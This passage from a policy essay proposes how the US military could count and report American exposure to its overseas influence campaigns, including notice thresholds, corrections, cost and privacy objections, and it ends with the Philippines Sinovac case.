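A rule to close this gap would have three parts, and the easiest is counting how much of the material reaches Americans. A command could record the American share of each campaign's views from figures that platforms already provide. Counting how often American news sites and chatbots repeat the planted material is harder, because someone has to search for it. The independent office that Congress told the Pentagon to choose to measure its operations' impact could do this work.

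The Pentagon could then add the figures to the annual report it already sends to Congress. A campaign that reached a large American audience would need faster notice, which should be required when American views exceed either a set number or a set share of the total. With a threshold of 1 per cent alone, a campaign with 67 million views could draw 600,000 of them from Americans without requiring notice. A campaign with only 12,000 views could draw three-quarters of them from Americans and still fall below a threshold of 10,000 American views.

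The command could begin a correction with steps that reveal nothing, such as ending the paid promotion or excluding the United States from it. If the material was false or hid its sponsor, the command would also have to notify the outlets that repeated it. For a secret operation, Congress could receive the correction first and set a date for publishing it.

No public estimate of the cost exists. Counting views should be cheap. Searching for replay would need permanent staff and would cost more as the volume of generated content grew, though AI could do much of the searching.

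The privacy objection is serious. Canada's experience shows how easily soldiers who set out to understand the information environment at home end up reading citizens' political posts. Giving only totals to a civilian office would reduce this danger. The totals would be imprecise because some viewers hide their location, but even with an error of a few percentage points, Congress could still tell a campaign with almost no American viewers from one with many.

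Military planners would object more strongly to correction. Naming the sponsor can end an operation and endanger a local writer, and a correction also shows the false claim to people who had never seen it. Commanders who feared having to publish a correction might avoid English or leave open platforms, and could lose legitimate audiences as a result. These are good reasons to let officials delay a public correction when lives are at risk, but much weaker reasons to refuse to count or to keep the count from the committees that oversee the work.

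Members of Congress may read the figures in confidential reports and do nothing. Publishing a total each year, without naming the operations, would put some pressure on them to act and reveal little to an adversary.

A rule of this kind would protect only the home public. The Filipinos who read the military's posts about Sinovac were the target audience, so they would not have appeared in its figures or been owed a correction.
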